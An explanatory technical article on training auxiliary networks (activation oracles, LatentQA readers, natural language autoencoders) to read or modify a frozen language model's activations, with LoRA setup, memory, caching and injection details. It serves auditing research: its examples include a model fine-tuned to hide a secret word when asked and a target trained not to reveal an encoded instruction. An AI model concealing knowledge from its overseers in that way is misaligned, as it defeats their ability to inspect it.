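# Attaching auxiliary networks to frozen language models to read or modify their internal activations

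## A second network on top of a frozen one

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer before it produces a word. Researchers can attach a second network to the model and train it to describe these activations in ordinary language or to change them, while the first model's weights stay fixed. Most work on the technique dates from 2024 or later, and much of it is meant for auditing, which means finding out what a model has learned that its answers don't reveal.

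In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give an example based on the party game Taboo. They use a model fine-tuned to lead the user towards a secret word, "tree", without ever saying it. When asked directly for the word, the model gives a harmless non-answer. The researchers run it on a short prompt and copy its activations at the point where its reply begins. They insert these activations into the input of a second model, next to a question about the secret word, and the second model writes "tree". The word does not appear in the prompt, and the second model was never trained on activations from a Taboo model. The example is a favorable one, since the second model named the right word only 21% of the time across the Taboo models in the main test.

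### What there is to read

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Each layer in a stack then computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them, so each token position has one running vector, called the residual stream, that passes through the whole stack. An activation is this vector at one token position after one layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and uses the scores to choose the next token.

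The Taboo models are based on Google's Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers and 3,584 numbers per activation (Prasanth K, 2026, *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*). A twenty-token prompt therefore produces 840 activations, or about three million numbers, none of them labeled.

A single activation can still hold a lot of information. Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at the start of the reply can depend on the whole prompt. It can also depend on information found only in the model's weights. For example, to give hints about trees, the Taboo model has to compute something that distinguishes trees from everything else, and the result has to pass through the residual stream. Experiments are needed to determine whether it takes a form that a second network can read.

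A model's weights are the numbers in its matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the activations are computed anew each time. Training calculates, for each weight, a small change that would reduce the error, and then makes that change. If a weight is frozen, the training program skips the change. A frozen model can therefore supply activations throughout another network's training run while its own weights stay the same.

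### LoRA

The usual way to get new behaviour from frozen weights is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft as a cheap substitute for retraining a whole model. Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, which turns an input vector x into Wx. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, which do receive training:

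h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

A is an r × k matrix and B is a d × r matrix, where the rank r is small compared with d and k. A reduces x to r numbers, and B expands these to d numbers. The constant α sets the strength of the addition. The adapted model behaves as if its matrix were W + (α/r)BA.

Karvonen and colleagues use rank 64 and α = 128, so the factor in front is 2. At that rank, a square matrix of width 3,584 gets about 459,000 trained numbers beside its 12.8 million frozen ones, or one for every 28. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and put adapters on only some of the matrices, which shrank the file for one fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

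B starts at zero, so BA is also zero, and at the first training step the adapted model computes exactly what the frozen one does. The added term (α/r)BAx also stays separate from W, so skipping it restores the original model.

A small adapter can have a large effect on activations, though. Prasanth K trained ordinary instruction-following adapters on Gemma-2-9B and measured how far they moved the activations. At rank 4, with under 0.05% of the model's parameter count, the average shift had a length of about 18 after layer 5 and about 321 after layer 38. Some of that increase may reflect the tendency of activations to grow with depth, and the result comes from one preprint by an independent researcher. The switch matters because activations that a program records while the adapter is on are no longer those of the original model.

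### Reading, writing and three ways to attach

The frozen model under study is the target model, and the second network is the auxiliary model. A reader is an auxiliary model that takes in activations and produces text about them. Injection places an activation inside the reader's computation, usually at a placeholder token, which is a dummy word in the reader's prompt. A writer takes in text or some other instruction and produces an activation or a change to one. Reading produces a claim about what an activation contains. An experimenter can test that claim by using a writer to alter the activation and checking whether the target's behaviour changes to match.

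One network can do both jobs. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, train a reader to answer questions about activations, then calculate how an activation would have to change for the reader to give some desired answer. (In practice they push that change into the target's weights, at which point the target is no longer frozen.)

For their open-weight models, Karvonen and colleagues attach the reader as a switchable LoRA adapter on the target's weights, so the reader and target share one copy of the large matrices. The program turns the adapter off, runs the target on some text and collects activations. It then turns the adapter on and runs the same weights as the reader.

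For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, the same researchers instead trained every parameter of a separate copy of the model. This requires room for two complete models, but the copy's weights can change without restriction. The results don't show which approach reads activations better, because the Haiku reader also used a different prompt format, a different injection method and activations from only one layer.

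A writer has to output an activation rather than a word, so a copy of the target model cut off at some layer suits it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses such a copy to reconstruct an activation from layer l of the target from a written description. The copy keeps only the first l layers and takes the description as input. A learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) is then applied to the last token's vector after layer l to produce the reconstruction. The layers above l aren't needed, since they would only carry that vector on towards a next-word prediction.

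### Why the second network is usually a copy of the first

The auxiliary model does not have to resemble its target. In *Meta-Models*, Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024) used Microsoft's small phi-2 to read activations from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, an unrelated model. But a copy of the target has much less to learn. Its vectors have the same length, so it can take in the target's activations without conversion. Directions also have the same meaning in both models. If a direction in the target's layer 20 is associated with French text, the same is true in layer 20 of the copy, and the copy's higher layers already turn that direction into French words. An unrelated network would have to learn from examples what the target's directions mean.

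Even with this head start, a copy needs training before it can work as a reader. Activations are usually injected at or near the bottom of the reader, where the weights normally receive ordinary token vectors, and an activation from the middle of the target looks quite different. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with an untrained copy, it produced nonsense, and they had to fine-tune it on text summaries before the main training. They also found that the injected vector needs to be large, and in their open-weight models much larger than a normal token's vector. They hypothesize that a large vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged, since each layer only adds to it, and so reaches the depth at which the weights can process it. They have not studied the mechanism carefully, but this explanation fits how the residual stream works.

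### Earlier tools

Researchers had several ways to interpret an activation before trained readers existed. All are still in use, and each gives a much narrower kind of output than a trained reader does.

A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies the activation by a trained list of weights and returns a number, such as the probability that the text is a positive film review. Each property needs its own probe and its own labelled examples, so an auditor would have to suspect a property, such as "tree", before a probe for it could help.

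The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020, needs no training at all. It takes an activation h from a middle layer and applies the model's final step to it early:

p = softmax(Uh)

Here U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. "Tree" might well appear near the top, but the ranking would not show whether the tree is a secret, a topic or just the next word. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) also note in *Patchscopes* that such methods are substantially less accurate in the early layers.

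Sparse autoencoders break an activation into ingredients. The network computes a long list of feature strengths z and rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c), ĥ = Dz + b

E and D are trained matrices, b and c are trained constant vectors, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. Training rewards a rebuilt ĥ close to h and penalises large totals in z, so most features end up at zero. The public sparse autoencoders that Prasanth K used for Gemma-2-9B have 16,384 features per layer. The autoencoder gives a short list of active features, each with a number and a strength. A person or another language model still has to work out what each feature means, typically from the texts on which it is strongest.

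### History: from patching to trained readers

In January 2024 Ghandeharioun and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed using the language model itself to translate its activations into words. They take an activation from one prompt, patch it into another, such as "The capital of X is", in place of X, and have the model continue the text. The method needs no training, and on twelve tasks about facts and common sense it beat linear probes in six and did about as well in five more. It also gave the first view of a progression that a probe could hardly express. As the activation for the last word of "Alexander the Great" was taken from higher and higher layers, the model's descriptions went from Great Britain to the Great Depression and only then to Alexander. In March, *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) introduced a similar method by which a model explains its own internal vectors. Pan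 and colleagues later called these methods brittle and attributed this to the mismatch between activations and the token vectors that a model normally takes in.

Later work tried to fix this by training the reader. In October 2024 Costarelli and colleagues trained a reader to answer yes-or-no questions about sentiment, emotion and language, then tested it on whether the target was lying. Training on sentiment alone gave an accuracy of about 0.75, but adding emotion and language data lowered it to about 0.5, which is chance. There were only two runs per setting, so this is weak evidence of a general skill. In December 2024 Pan and colleagues moved to open-ended questions, and their trained reader scored on average 38 percentage points above untrained patching across six kinds of factual question. A year later Karvonen and colleagues broadened the training to about a million examples of several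 kinds and called the result an activation oracle. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder, which trains a reader and a writer together so that the writer can rebuild the activation from the reader's text. Its main training phase doesn't need questions or correct answers.

### What free text adds, and what it costs

A reader's output can express how two things are related in one sentence, for example that the model is playing a guessing game and the hidden word is "tree". A sparse autoencoder could at best list a feature for games and a feature for trees, and the auditor would have to work out the connection. Users of a reader also don't need to choose the categories beforehand. Anthropic's summary of the activation-oracle work describes the hope as probes "on demand", where the researcher writes the property in words instead of training a new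 classifier.

Free text is slow to produce because every answer takes several passes through a large model, while a probe takes one multiplication. An activation oracle also answers only the questions somebody thinks to ask. A sparse autoencoder can in principle find things nobody was looking for, and natural language autoencoders have some of this advantage because they describe an activation without needing a question.

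The more serious difficulty is that the reader is itself a capable language model. Anthropic gives the example of a target that represents several facts about a user but has not inferred from them that the user is Irish. A probe computes only a single weighted sum, so it has little capacity to make that inference itself. A reader could make it easily, and its answer would look the same as if the target had already made it.

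## Running two models on one set of weights

A reader attached as a switchable LoRA adapter shares the target's large matrices. This saves a lot of memory but allows errors that are hard to notice, because a program with the adapter in the wrong state usually still produces fluent answers.

Turning adapters off is also useful outside activation reading. The *disable_adapter* function in torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, disables every adapter in a network while a block of code runs, then enables them again. PyTorch's example is direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This method compares the model with the original during training, and turning the adapters off gives the original model without a second copy.

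### One training step

Suppose the training example is a film review, the question is whether the review is positive, and the target is Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model from Alibaba. In simplified form, one step looks like this:

```
for example in training_data:

    # Pass 1: the target
    turn adapter OFF
    without recording gradients:
        run frozen weights on example.review, up to layer 18
        v = residual stream after layer 18 at the chosen tokens

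    # Pass 2: the reader
    turn adapter ON
    run the same weights on example.question + example.answer,
        injecting v at the placeholder tokens
    loss = error in predicting the tokens of example.answer

    # Update
    compute the gradient of loss for A and B
    change A and B; leave W as it is
```

In the first pass, the program keeps only the vectors needed later, such as those at three tokens near the end of the review. Layers 19 to 36 don't need to run. "Without recording gradients" means the program doesn't save the intermediate results that training would need. This saves memory and makes the captured vectors constants during training.

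It matters that the first-pass activations are constants because, if the adapter were on during that pass and gradients could flow back through it, training could reduce the error by changing the activations instead of improving the reader. The reader might then score very well on activations that the original target never produces.

In the second pass the reader gets a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", which is the format that Karvonen and colleagues use. The question marks in the middle are placeholder tokens, and the program injects one captured vector at each of them. The review itself is not in the prompt. The correct answer, "Yes", follows the question, and the loss is the usual one for language models:

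L = −Σ log p(yₜ | q, v, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here q is the reader's prompt, v denotes the injected vectors, yₜ is the answer's t-th token, and the sum runs over the answer's tokens only. To compute the gradients of L with respect to A and B, the program must also backpropagate through the frozen matrices, but it doesn't change them.

### Memory

Qwen3-8B has about 8.2 billion parameters, which take up 16.4 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. A second full copy would take up another 16.4 GB.

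An adapter of rank r on a matrix with d rows and k columns adds r(d + k) numbers. According to Alibaba's published configuration, the model's vectors have 4,096 numbers, and each layer has seven large matrices. Two of them (query and output) are 4,096 by 4,096, two (key and value) connect 4,096 numbers to 1,024, and the three feed-forward matrices connect 4,096 to 12,288. At rank 64, one layer therefore needs

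64 × [2(4,096 + 4,096) + 2(4,096 + 1,024) + 3(4,096 + 12,288)] ≈ 4.85 million

trained numbers. Over 36 layers this comes to about 175 million, or 0.35 GB, which is 2% of the cost of a second copy. The same calculation for Llama-3.3-70B gives an adapter of about 1.7 GB, against 140 GB for another copy.

These figures assume adapters on all the linear layers, as in Karvonen and colleagues' setup. According to its documentation, Hugging Face's PEFT library adapts only the query and value matrices by default. At rank 64, that would leave the Qwen reader with about 31 million trained parameters. According to the same documentation, adapters on all linear layers can match full fine-tuning. But that claim is about fine-tuning in general, and reading activations may be harder to learn than a new writing style.

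The gap is wider during training. A common setup with the AdamW optimizer uses about 16 bytes of memory for each trained parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A frozen parameter uses only the two bytes for its weight.

| Qwen3-8B | Reader as rank-64 adapter | Reader as full copy |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 16.7 GB | 32.8 GB |
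| Training | about 19 GB | about 148 GB |

Both columns include the target model but not the working memory for the text being processed, which can add many gigabytes. Still, the adapter version fits on a single Nvidia H100, a data-center processor with 80 GB of memory, while the full copy under this recipe doesn't.

### Storing activations or computing them again

Karvonen and colleagues recompute the target's activations at every step rather than running the target once over all the training texts and saving the activations to disk. They give the storage needed for full sequences as the reason.

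The storage needed depends on what one saves. The training set has exactly a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the reader predicts nearby text, half the time from a single vector and half the time from a run of 1 to 50. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no classification questions, two-thirds of which use one vector. The last 64,000 are questions about a system prompt, the standing instructions given to a chat model before the conversation. Half of these use one to three vectors, and the other half use a vector for every token in some portion of the conversation. The first two groups use about 11 million vectors. If the portions in the last group average 200 tokens (an assumption), they add 6.4 million. One Qwen3-8B activation takes 8 KB at 16 bits, so the total is about 143 GB, which fits easily on an ordinary disk.

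But this works only if the researcher has fixed the layer and the tokens for every example beforehand. To stay free to choose among three layers and all positions, with prompts of 200 tokens, one would have to store

1,000,000 × 200 × 3 × 8 KB ≈ 4.9 TB

and twice as much for Llama-3.3-70B, whose vectors are twice as long. Keeping all 36 layers of Qwen would take about 59 TB. It would also tie the data to one exact version of the target.

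Recomputing activations takes few resources by comparison. By the usual estimate, a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and backpropagating through frozen matrices takes about two more, so the reader pass takes about four. The target pass only runs forwards, and it takes about one if it stops at the chosen layer, which is halfway up on average. With prompts of equal length, recomputing activations adds roughly a quarter to the compute for each step.

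### Settings and running time

For their three open-weight models, Karvonen and colleagues use rank 64, α = 128 and a dropout of 0.05, so training randomly zeroes 5% of the numbers entering the adapter. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises to 1e-5 over the first tenth of training and then falls steadily to zero. Each update averages over 16 examples, or 64 for Llama-3.3-70B.

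Training took about 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B and about 12 for Gemma-2-9B. If the Qwen run went through the million examples once, it processed about 28 per second. Llama-3.3-70B took about 90 GPU-hours on H200s, which have 141 GB of memory each. Four ran in parallel, so training took less than a day. Each GPU held the whole model, and at 16 bits the weights alone would have filled its memory, which is presumably why the researchers stored them at 8 bits.

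The learning rate mattered little for a reader trained on the full data mix. On Gemma-2-9B, results were fairly stable from 1e-6 to 1e-4, and only 3e-4 clearly disrupted training. A reader trained only on system-prompt questions was more sensitive to it. On a test of identifying which gender a target had learned to assume for its user, that reader scored 91% at the best learning rate and 65% at the second best. Someone comparing readers at only one learning rate each could easily mistake a difference like this for a difference in method.

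Others have since used the recipe on models of other sizes. Akzium's *Activation Oracle for google/gemma-2-2b-it* gives the same rank, α and dropout for a 2-billion-parameter model. EvilScript's *activation oracle Qwen3 6 27B* takes activations from the same relative depths as Karvonen and colleagues (25%, 50% and 75%), which are layers 16, 32 and 48 in that model. Both publish only the adapter, so the user has to supply the base model. Akzium also notes that loading the adapter isn't enough to reproduce the method, because the injection step is separate code. Without that code, the reader's prompt contains meaningless placeholders, but the reader can still write an answer.

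### Merging destroys the switch

Keeping an adapter separate makes the model somewhat slower, because each adapted matrix needs two extra multiplications. The usual remedy is to merge the adapter by computing W + (α/r)BA once and storing the result in place of W. PyTorch's published merging code then deletes A and B, so the adapter can no longer be turned off. The merged model can only run as the reader, and any activations captured from it would be the reader's rather than the target's.

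PEFT can merge an adapter reversibly with merge_adapter, which keeps A and B so that unmerge_adapter can subtract their product from W later, while merge_and_unload discards them. The common 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits, so adding the product and subtracting it again can leave small rounding errors in W. Reloading the original weights before capturing activations avoids these errors.

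Some reader models are distributed with their adapters already merged into the base model's weights. For example, ceselder distributes one for Qwen3-8B as a complete set of 16-bit weights. Running it alongside its target model requires enough memory for both, which gives up the main advantage of adapters.

### Caches

While a language model generates text, its attention layers keep the keys and values of earlier tokens so that they don't have to recompute them for every new token. For Qwen3-8B, this key-value cache takes about 0.15 MB per token. The adapter changes the matrices that produce keys and values, as well as the vectors that enter all but the lowest layers. A cache filled with the adapter off is therefore wrong once the adapter is on.

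If a program switches models without clearing the cache, the reader attends to keys and values that the target computed from its own prompt. The reader could then access the original text through its attention layers, so a correct answer would no longer be evidence that it had read the injected activation. Questioning a reader in the middle of a long conversation with the target therefore requires keeping two separate caches.

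Serving software can cause a related error. To save computation, many servers keep the cache for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same tokens. A reader's prompt always contains the same placeholder tokens, whatever vectors the program injects there. A server that compares only tokens will therefore see the same beginning in questions about two different activations, and it may answer the second question using the first activation. The operator has to turn off this reuse for readers or make the server compare the vectors too.

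One kind of reuse is safe. An auditor who wants to ask twenty questions about the same activations can compute the keys and values for the first part of the prompt once and keep them. This works because the vectors come before the question in the format above, and a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it.

### Padding, dropout and precision

A GPU processes several prompts together as a rectangular block, so the program fills out the shorter ones with padding tokens. Suppose a 12-token prompt shares a block with a 20-token prompt and the padding goes on the left. The short prompt's fifth token is then at position 13. If the program still reads position 5, it captures a padding token's vector, and nothing in the output reveals the mistake. The same shift can put the injection in the wrong place in the reader's prompt. A simple safeguard is to print the tokens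 at the positions the program uses.

Karvonen and colleagues reduce padding by sorting examples by length within groups of 320 before forming batches. This made training about 30% faster without changing the results. Sorting doesn't remove the need to adjust positions, since lengths within a batch still differ.

The first pass should run in evaluation mode, which turns dropout off. The reader's own dropout has no effect in this pass, because it acts inside the adapter and the adapter is off. But the target may have dropout of its own, for example in an adapter from an earlier fine-tuning. In training mode, that dropout would make the same text produce slightly different activations each time.

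Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, and the rounding slightly changes the activations. For Llama-3.3-70B, Karvonen and colleagues trained and evaluated the reader at the same 8-bit precision, so their results don't cover a reader that moves from one precision to another. People do this in practice. Users who follow the instructions for *qwen3.6 35b a3b activation oracle* load the reader on a 4-bit version of its base model, which reduces the weights from roughly 70 GB to under 20 GB, and then inject activations they have collected separately. If those activations come from a 16-bit target, they no longer match the weights used to interpret them. The mismatch may well be small, but it would be worth comparing answers at both precisions before relying on the 4-bit version.

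### Targets that are adapters themselves

Auditors often want to read a fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuning may itself be a LoRA adapter. The same frozen weights then carry two adapters, one that turns the original model into the target and one that turns it into the reader. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes how to switch between them. A model can hold several named adapters. `set_adapter` activates one and disables the others while keeping them in memory, and `disable_adapters` turns all of them off.

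That last function works for an ordinary target but not here, because with everything off, the program captures the activations of the original model. In the Taboo example, these would come from plain Gemma, which has no secret word. The reader would still answer, and the researcher might conclude that it can't find secrets, even though the activations it was given contained none.

Activating both adapters together is also a mistake. Hugging Face lets set_adapter take a list of names, and each matrix would then become W plus both additions, a combination that nobody has trained. The correct states are these:

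| Purpose of the pass | Target's adapter | Reader's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the original model's activations | off | off |
| Capture the fine-tuned target's activations | on | off |
| Answer questions about either | off | on |

Some audits use all three passes. To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Karvonen and colleagues ran the same prompt through the original and fine-tuned models and gave the reader the difference between their activations.

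Adapters also reduce the storage needed to study many targets. Twenty fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B would take up about 7 GB as rank-64 adapters, compared with 328 GB as full models. If the fine-tuning changed every weight, however, the target needs its own full copy and can't share matrices with a reader built on the original model.

stanleytheli handles a fine-tuned target differently. The instructions first merge the target's adapter into the base model and run three checks on the result, among them a test of how well it still predicts text. The program collects activations from the merged model, removes that model from memory, and loads the reader's adapter on top of the same merged weights. Merging is safe here because it makes the target the new frozen model and leaves the reader's adapter separate. The cost is an extra full-size model on disk, about 70 GB for the 35-billion-parameter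 model in question.

### Serving both models at once

Switching the adapter on and off for the whole model means that the target and reader take turns. PEFT can also run both in one batch. The user names an adapter for each row, and a special name selects the base model, so some rows can run as the target while others run as the reader. The target still has to compute an activation before the reader can receive it, so the gain comes from working on several transcripts at once. According to Hugging Face, the feature works for inference but not for training, fails with merged adapters, and slows down when a batch contains many different adapters. A general command to disable adapters also overrides the choices for individual rows.

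For long transcripts, most of the compute used to run a reader goes to generating text. A yes-or-no answer takes one or two tokens, but the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generate about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every position of a 10,000-token transcript therefore means generating five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit at around that transcript length. Sharing weights doesn't reduce this compute, since the reader has to generate the text either way.

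### Full copies

The Claude readers are full copies instead of adapters, and the autoencoders also need a writer. If the writer reconstructs a layer two-thirds of the way up, the target, reader and writer together have about 2.7 models' worth of weights. Training also requires memory for the reader's and writer's gradients and optimizer averages. It can take a lot of compute too. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the main training phase alone took about 576 H100-hours, mostly because of the training method and the model's size rather than the use of full copies.

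A full copy makes sense when there is enough memory for it. The reader can run on its own processors while the target keeps working, their caches can't get mixed up, and there is no adapter to leave on or off by mistake. But the copy loses its old abilities. The model card for *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, a public autoencoder reader, describes the released models as useless for general purposes. With an adapter, switching it off restores the original model.

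The Haiku reader was more sensitive to the learning rate than the adapter-based ones. Changing the rate sometimes improved its yes-or-no answers but worsened its open-ended ones, or the reverse. The researchers settled on a compromise and say it partly explains the reader's rather low classification scores. The sensitivity may have nothing to do with full fine-tuning, since the Haiku setup differed in other ways too. Autoencoders don't strictly need full copies either. *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, an open reproduction on a small model, uses LoRA adapters for both the reader and the writer. A direct comparison would train an adapter and a full copy with the same target, data and injection method, and search for the best learning rate separately for each.

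## Putting an activation into the reading model

An injected activation comes from a middle layer of the target model and usually enters the reading model at an early layer, where vectors have different lengths and their directions have different meanings.

The norm of a vector v, written |v|, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Norms in the residual stream tend to grow with depth because every layer adds something, so an activation from layer 18 is typically much longer than the token vector it replaces. A token vector identifies a word, but by layer 18 the vector at the same position may also reflect the topic of the paragraph and the words likely to come next.

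Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, from 1 if they point the same way to 0 if they are perpendicular. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the similarity between a layer's activations and those of neighboring layers is very low at the first layer and fairly stable after it. Injecting the activation a layer or two above the bottom might therefore avoid much of the mismatch. Injecting it much higher leaves fewer layers to turn it into an answer.

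### The prompt

Karvonen and colleagues use the layout of the film-review prompt in the previous section, "Layer 18: ? ? ?" followed by a question. The layer number is useful because one reader handles activations from three layers, and a direction can mean different things at each. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) uses the same layout with ten placeholders, one for each of the last ten tokens of the target's prompt.

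The LatentQA reader of Pan and colleagues takes a string of question marks as placeholders, one for each activation, typically about 50. A natural language autoencoder uses only one placeholder, between two tags in a fixed prompt. The prompt asks the model to describe the enclosed vector in four or five snippets of text.

The choice of placeholder can matter if the injection happens at a later layer. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) used a reserved token with no ordinary meaning so that the placeholder itself could not affect the description. This precaution turned out to be unnecessary because the method replaces the placeholder's vector at the embedding layer, before any other layer has processed it. If a program injects at layer 10, the earlier layers have already processed the placeholder, and later tokens can still attend to the results.

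The injection also has to affect every word of the reader's answer. With a key-value cache, one injection is enough because the program processes the prompt only once. Without a cache, the program reprocesses the whole prompt for every new word and has to inject the activation each time, as *SelfIE* defines the procedure. Otherwise, the reader would compute every word after the first from a plain question mark instead of the injected activation.

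### Replacing the vector or adding to it

The simplest rule is replacement. The program discards the placeholder's vector h and puts the activation v in its place, either unchanged or rescaled to a fixed length. For their open-weight models, Karvonen and colleagues use norm-matched addition instead:

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

Dividing v by its norm gives a vector of length 1 in the same direction, and multiplying by |h| makes it as long as the placeholder's vector, h. For example, take the two-entry vectors h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 10). Then |h| = √(9 + 16) = 5 and v/|v| = (0, 1), so the program adds (0, 5) to h and gets h′ = (3, 9). Replacing h with v without rescaling would give (0, 10).

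For any v, the norm of h′ is between 0 and 2|h|. It equals |h|√(2 + 2 cos θ), where θ is the angle between h and v. In the example it is about 9.5, close to the maximum of 10, because h and v point in similar directions.

An activation of (0, 10,000) would also give (3, 9), since only the direction of v affects the result. Karvonen and colleagues wanted this property because their reader accepts ordinary activations, differences between two activations, and feature vectors from sparse autoencoders. Norm-matching brings all of them to one scale without separate calibration.

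Norm-matching removes information about the original vector's length. This matters most when the vector is a difference between activations. If fine-tuning has barely changed an activation, the difference is tiny and may be mostly noise, but norm-matching scales it to the same length as a large one. The reading model could then produce a fluent description of a change when almost nothing had changed. An auditor can guard against this by checking the norm of the difference before injecting it.

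Addition also leaves the placeholder's vector in the sum, at the same strength as the activation. This is probably harmless in a trained reader, because the placeholder is the same question mark in every training example and the adapter can learn to discount it.

### Norm growth, and where to inject

Karvonen and colleagues switched from replacement to addition after replacement caused problems in training. With replacement at layer 0, norms grew 20-fold. At layer 1 they grew 100,000-fold, in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models alike. The researchers don't explain why. Such growth is risky at 16-bit precision because a contribution of ordinary size would be lost to rounding when added to a number 100,000 times larger.

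Their evidence for injecting at layer 1 instead of layer 0 comes from one model, Llama-3.3-70B. Injecting at layer 1 gave about 10% lower training loss, and readers that used layer 0 scored 1 to 11% lower on the three evaluations. The largest gap was on a test where the reader had to recover an encoded instruction that the target had learned not to reveal. Training loss did not differ significantly for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the researchers did not run the evaluations at both layers for those models. They used layer 1 for all three open-weight readers but acknowledge that the choice may not matter for some models.

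(Anyone reproducing this should check the layer numbering in the code. Karvonen and colleagues describe layer 0 as the point immediately after the embedding layer, which would put layer 1 one layer higher. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes the same method as injecting after the second transformer layer.)

Pan and colleagues had earlier compared a much wider range of layers. They trained a LatentQA reader for each of 25 combinations of source layer and injection layer, using replacement throughout, and measured the error on held-out questions:

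| Source layer | Inject at 0 | at 7 | at 15 | at 22 | at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.165 | 1.277 | 1.374 | 1.435 | 1.564 |
| 7 | 1.114 | 1.024 | 1.119 | 1.222 | 1.311 |
| 15 | **1.013** | 1.017 | 1.076 | 1.171 | 1.269 |
| 22 | 1.039 | 1.049 | 1.102 | 1.168 | 1.268 |
| 30 | 1.067 | 1.084 | 1.129 | 1.176 | 1.261 |

Injecting an activation at the layer it came from works best for layer 7, but not for layers 15 and 30. An activation from layer 15 gives a lower error when injected at layer 0 than at layer 15, and one from layer 30 gives a much lower error at layer 0 than at layer 30. These results suggest that a mismatch between layers is not the main obstacle. Pan and colleagues explain that injecting at layer 0 gives the reader the most steps for processing the activation, while training teaches it to handle the mismatch. However, the difference between 1.013 and 1.017 is too small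 to support a firm conclusion, and the sweep has no column for layer 1.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes readers for Qwen3-8B that follow the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues, except that they add the activation at layer 18, halfway up the model, with a coefficient of 1. Vectors at that layer already have a similar scale, so norm-matching is less necessary. Pan and colleagues' sweep suggests that such a reader would probably do somewhat worse than one with injection near the bottom, but that sweep used a different model and replaced activations instead of adding to them.

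### The scaling constant in natural language autoencoders

Replacement at layer 0 can work well if the vector has a suitable length. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 uses it, with each activation normalized and then multiplied by a constant. So do the autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues:

h′ = α · v/|v|

Their rule of thumb for open-weight models is to run the target on a large corpus, collect the norms of its activations at the source layer, and set α near the 75th percentile of those norms. The injected vector then has about the same norm as a fairly large activation at that layer. A few extreme values barely affect a percentile, which is useful because Gemma-3-27B occasionally produces activations with norms far above the usual range.

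The rule came out of sweeps over α. For each value, the researchers trained the reader once on activations paired with the correct text summaries and once on activations with randomly assigned ones. They then chose the α with the largest gap in final loss:

gap(α) = L_random(α) − L_correct(α)

With random summaries, the activation doesn't help predict the text, so the reader can only learn what summaries generally look like. Any further improvement with the correct summaries has to come from the activation. The gap therefore estimates how much information the reader gets from the activation at a given α. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this measure imperfect because a large injected vector can shift the loss before training begins, but the best α was reasonably stable across models. The reader was sensitive to α, and they didn't tune it again for the main training phase.

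Their hypothesis about the large constant, that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged, is unconfirmed, but some arithmetic shows why it is plausible. If a layer adds a vector of length 5 to a perpendicular vector of the same length, the direction turns by 45 degrees. If the existing vector has length 100, it turns by only about 3 degrees.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that on Qwen3-8B, every run with autoencoder-style replacement did significantly worse than norm-matched addition after the second layer. The proposed explanation is that first-layer activations point in unusual directions, so a vector from a higher layer is most out of place there. The comparison was informal, and a poorly chosen α could also have hurt the replacement runs. The runs tested oracles that answer questions, so they don't show that autoencoders should switch to addition.

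The two accounts do agree that a strong signal helps. The improved oracles performed slightly better when their developers increased the strength of the addition beyond norm-matching. The developers suggest that language models tend to spread their attention over many tokens, and that a single token rarely carries everything needed for an answer. A longer vector may help counteract that tendency.

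### Learned converters

Researchers can also train a small network to convert activations into vectors that suit the reading model's input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues informally tried passing each activation through a learned affine map before injection. This improved performance slightly, and they weakly recommend it for future versions. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* makes the converter the main trained component and injects its output into the model at layer 0.

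*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses a more elaborate converter, which turns one activation into 64 soft tokens. These are vectors that the reader receives in place of ordinary token vectors. Each of 64 trained query vectors extracts its own mixture of information from the activation through two layers of attention. The first training stage keeps the language model frozen and trains only the converter to reconstruct the source text. The second stage trains the converter together with a LoRA adapter on the reader to answer questions.

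Spreading an activation over 64 positions means that no single token has to hold all of its information. But this requires a converter, a second trained component between the target and the answer, so an auditor has to consider whether an error came from the converter or the reading model.

### Which layer to read from

Researchers usually read activations from the target's middle layers. In the sweep above, layer 15 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers gave the lowest error, which Pan and colleagues attribute to richer representations of meaning in the middle layers. Karvonen and colleagues train at three depths (25%, 50% and 75%) and use 50% for their main evaluations.

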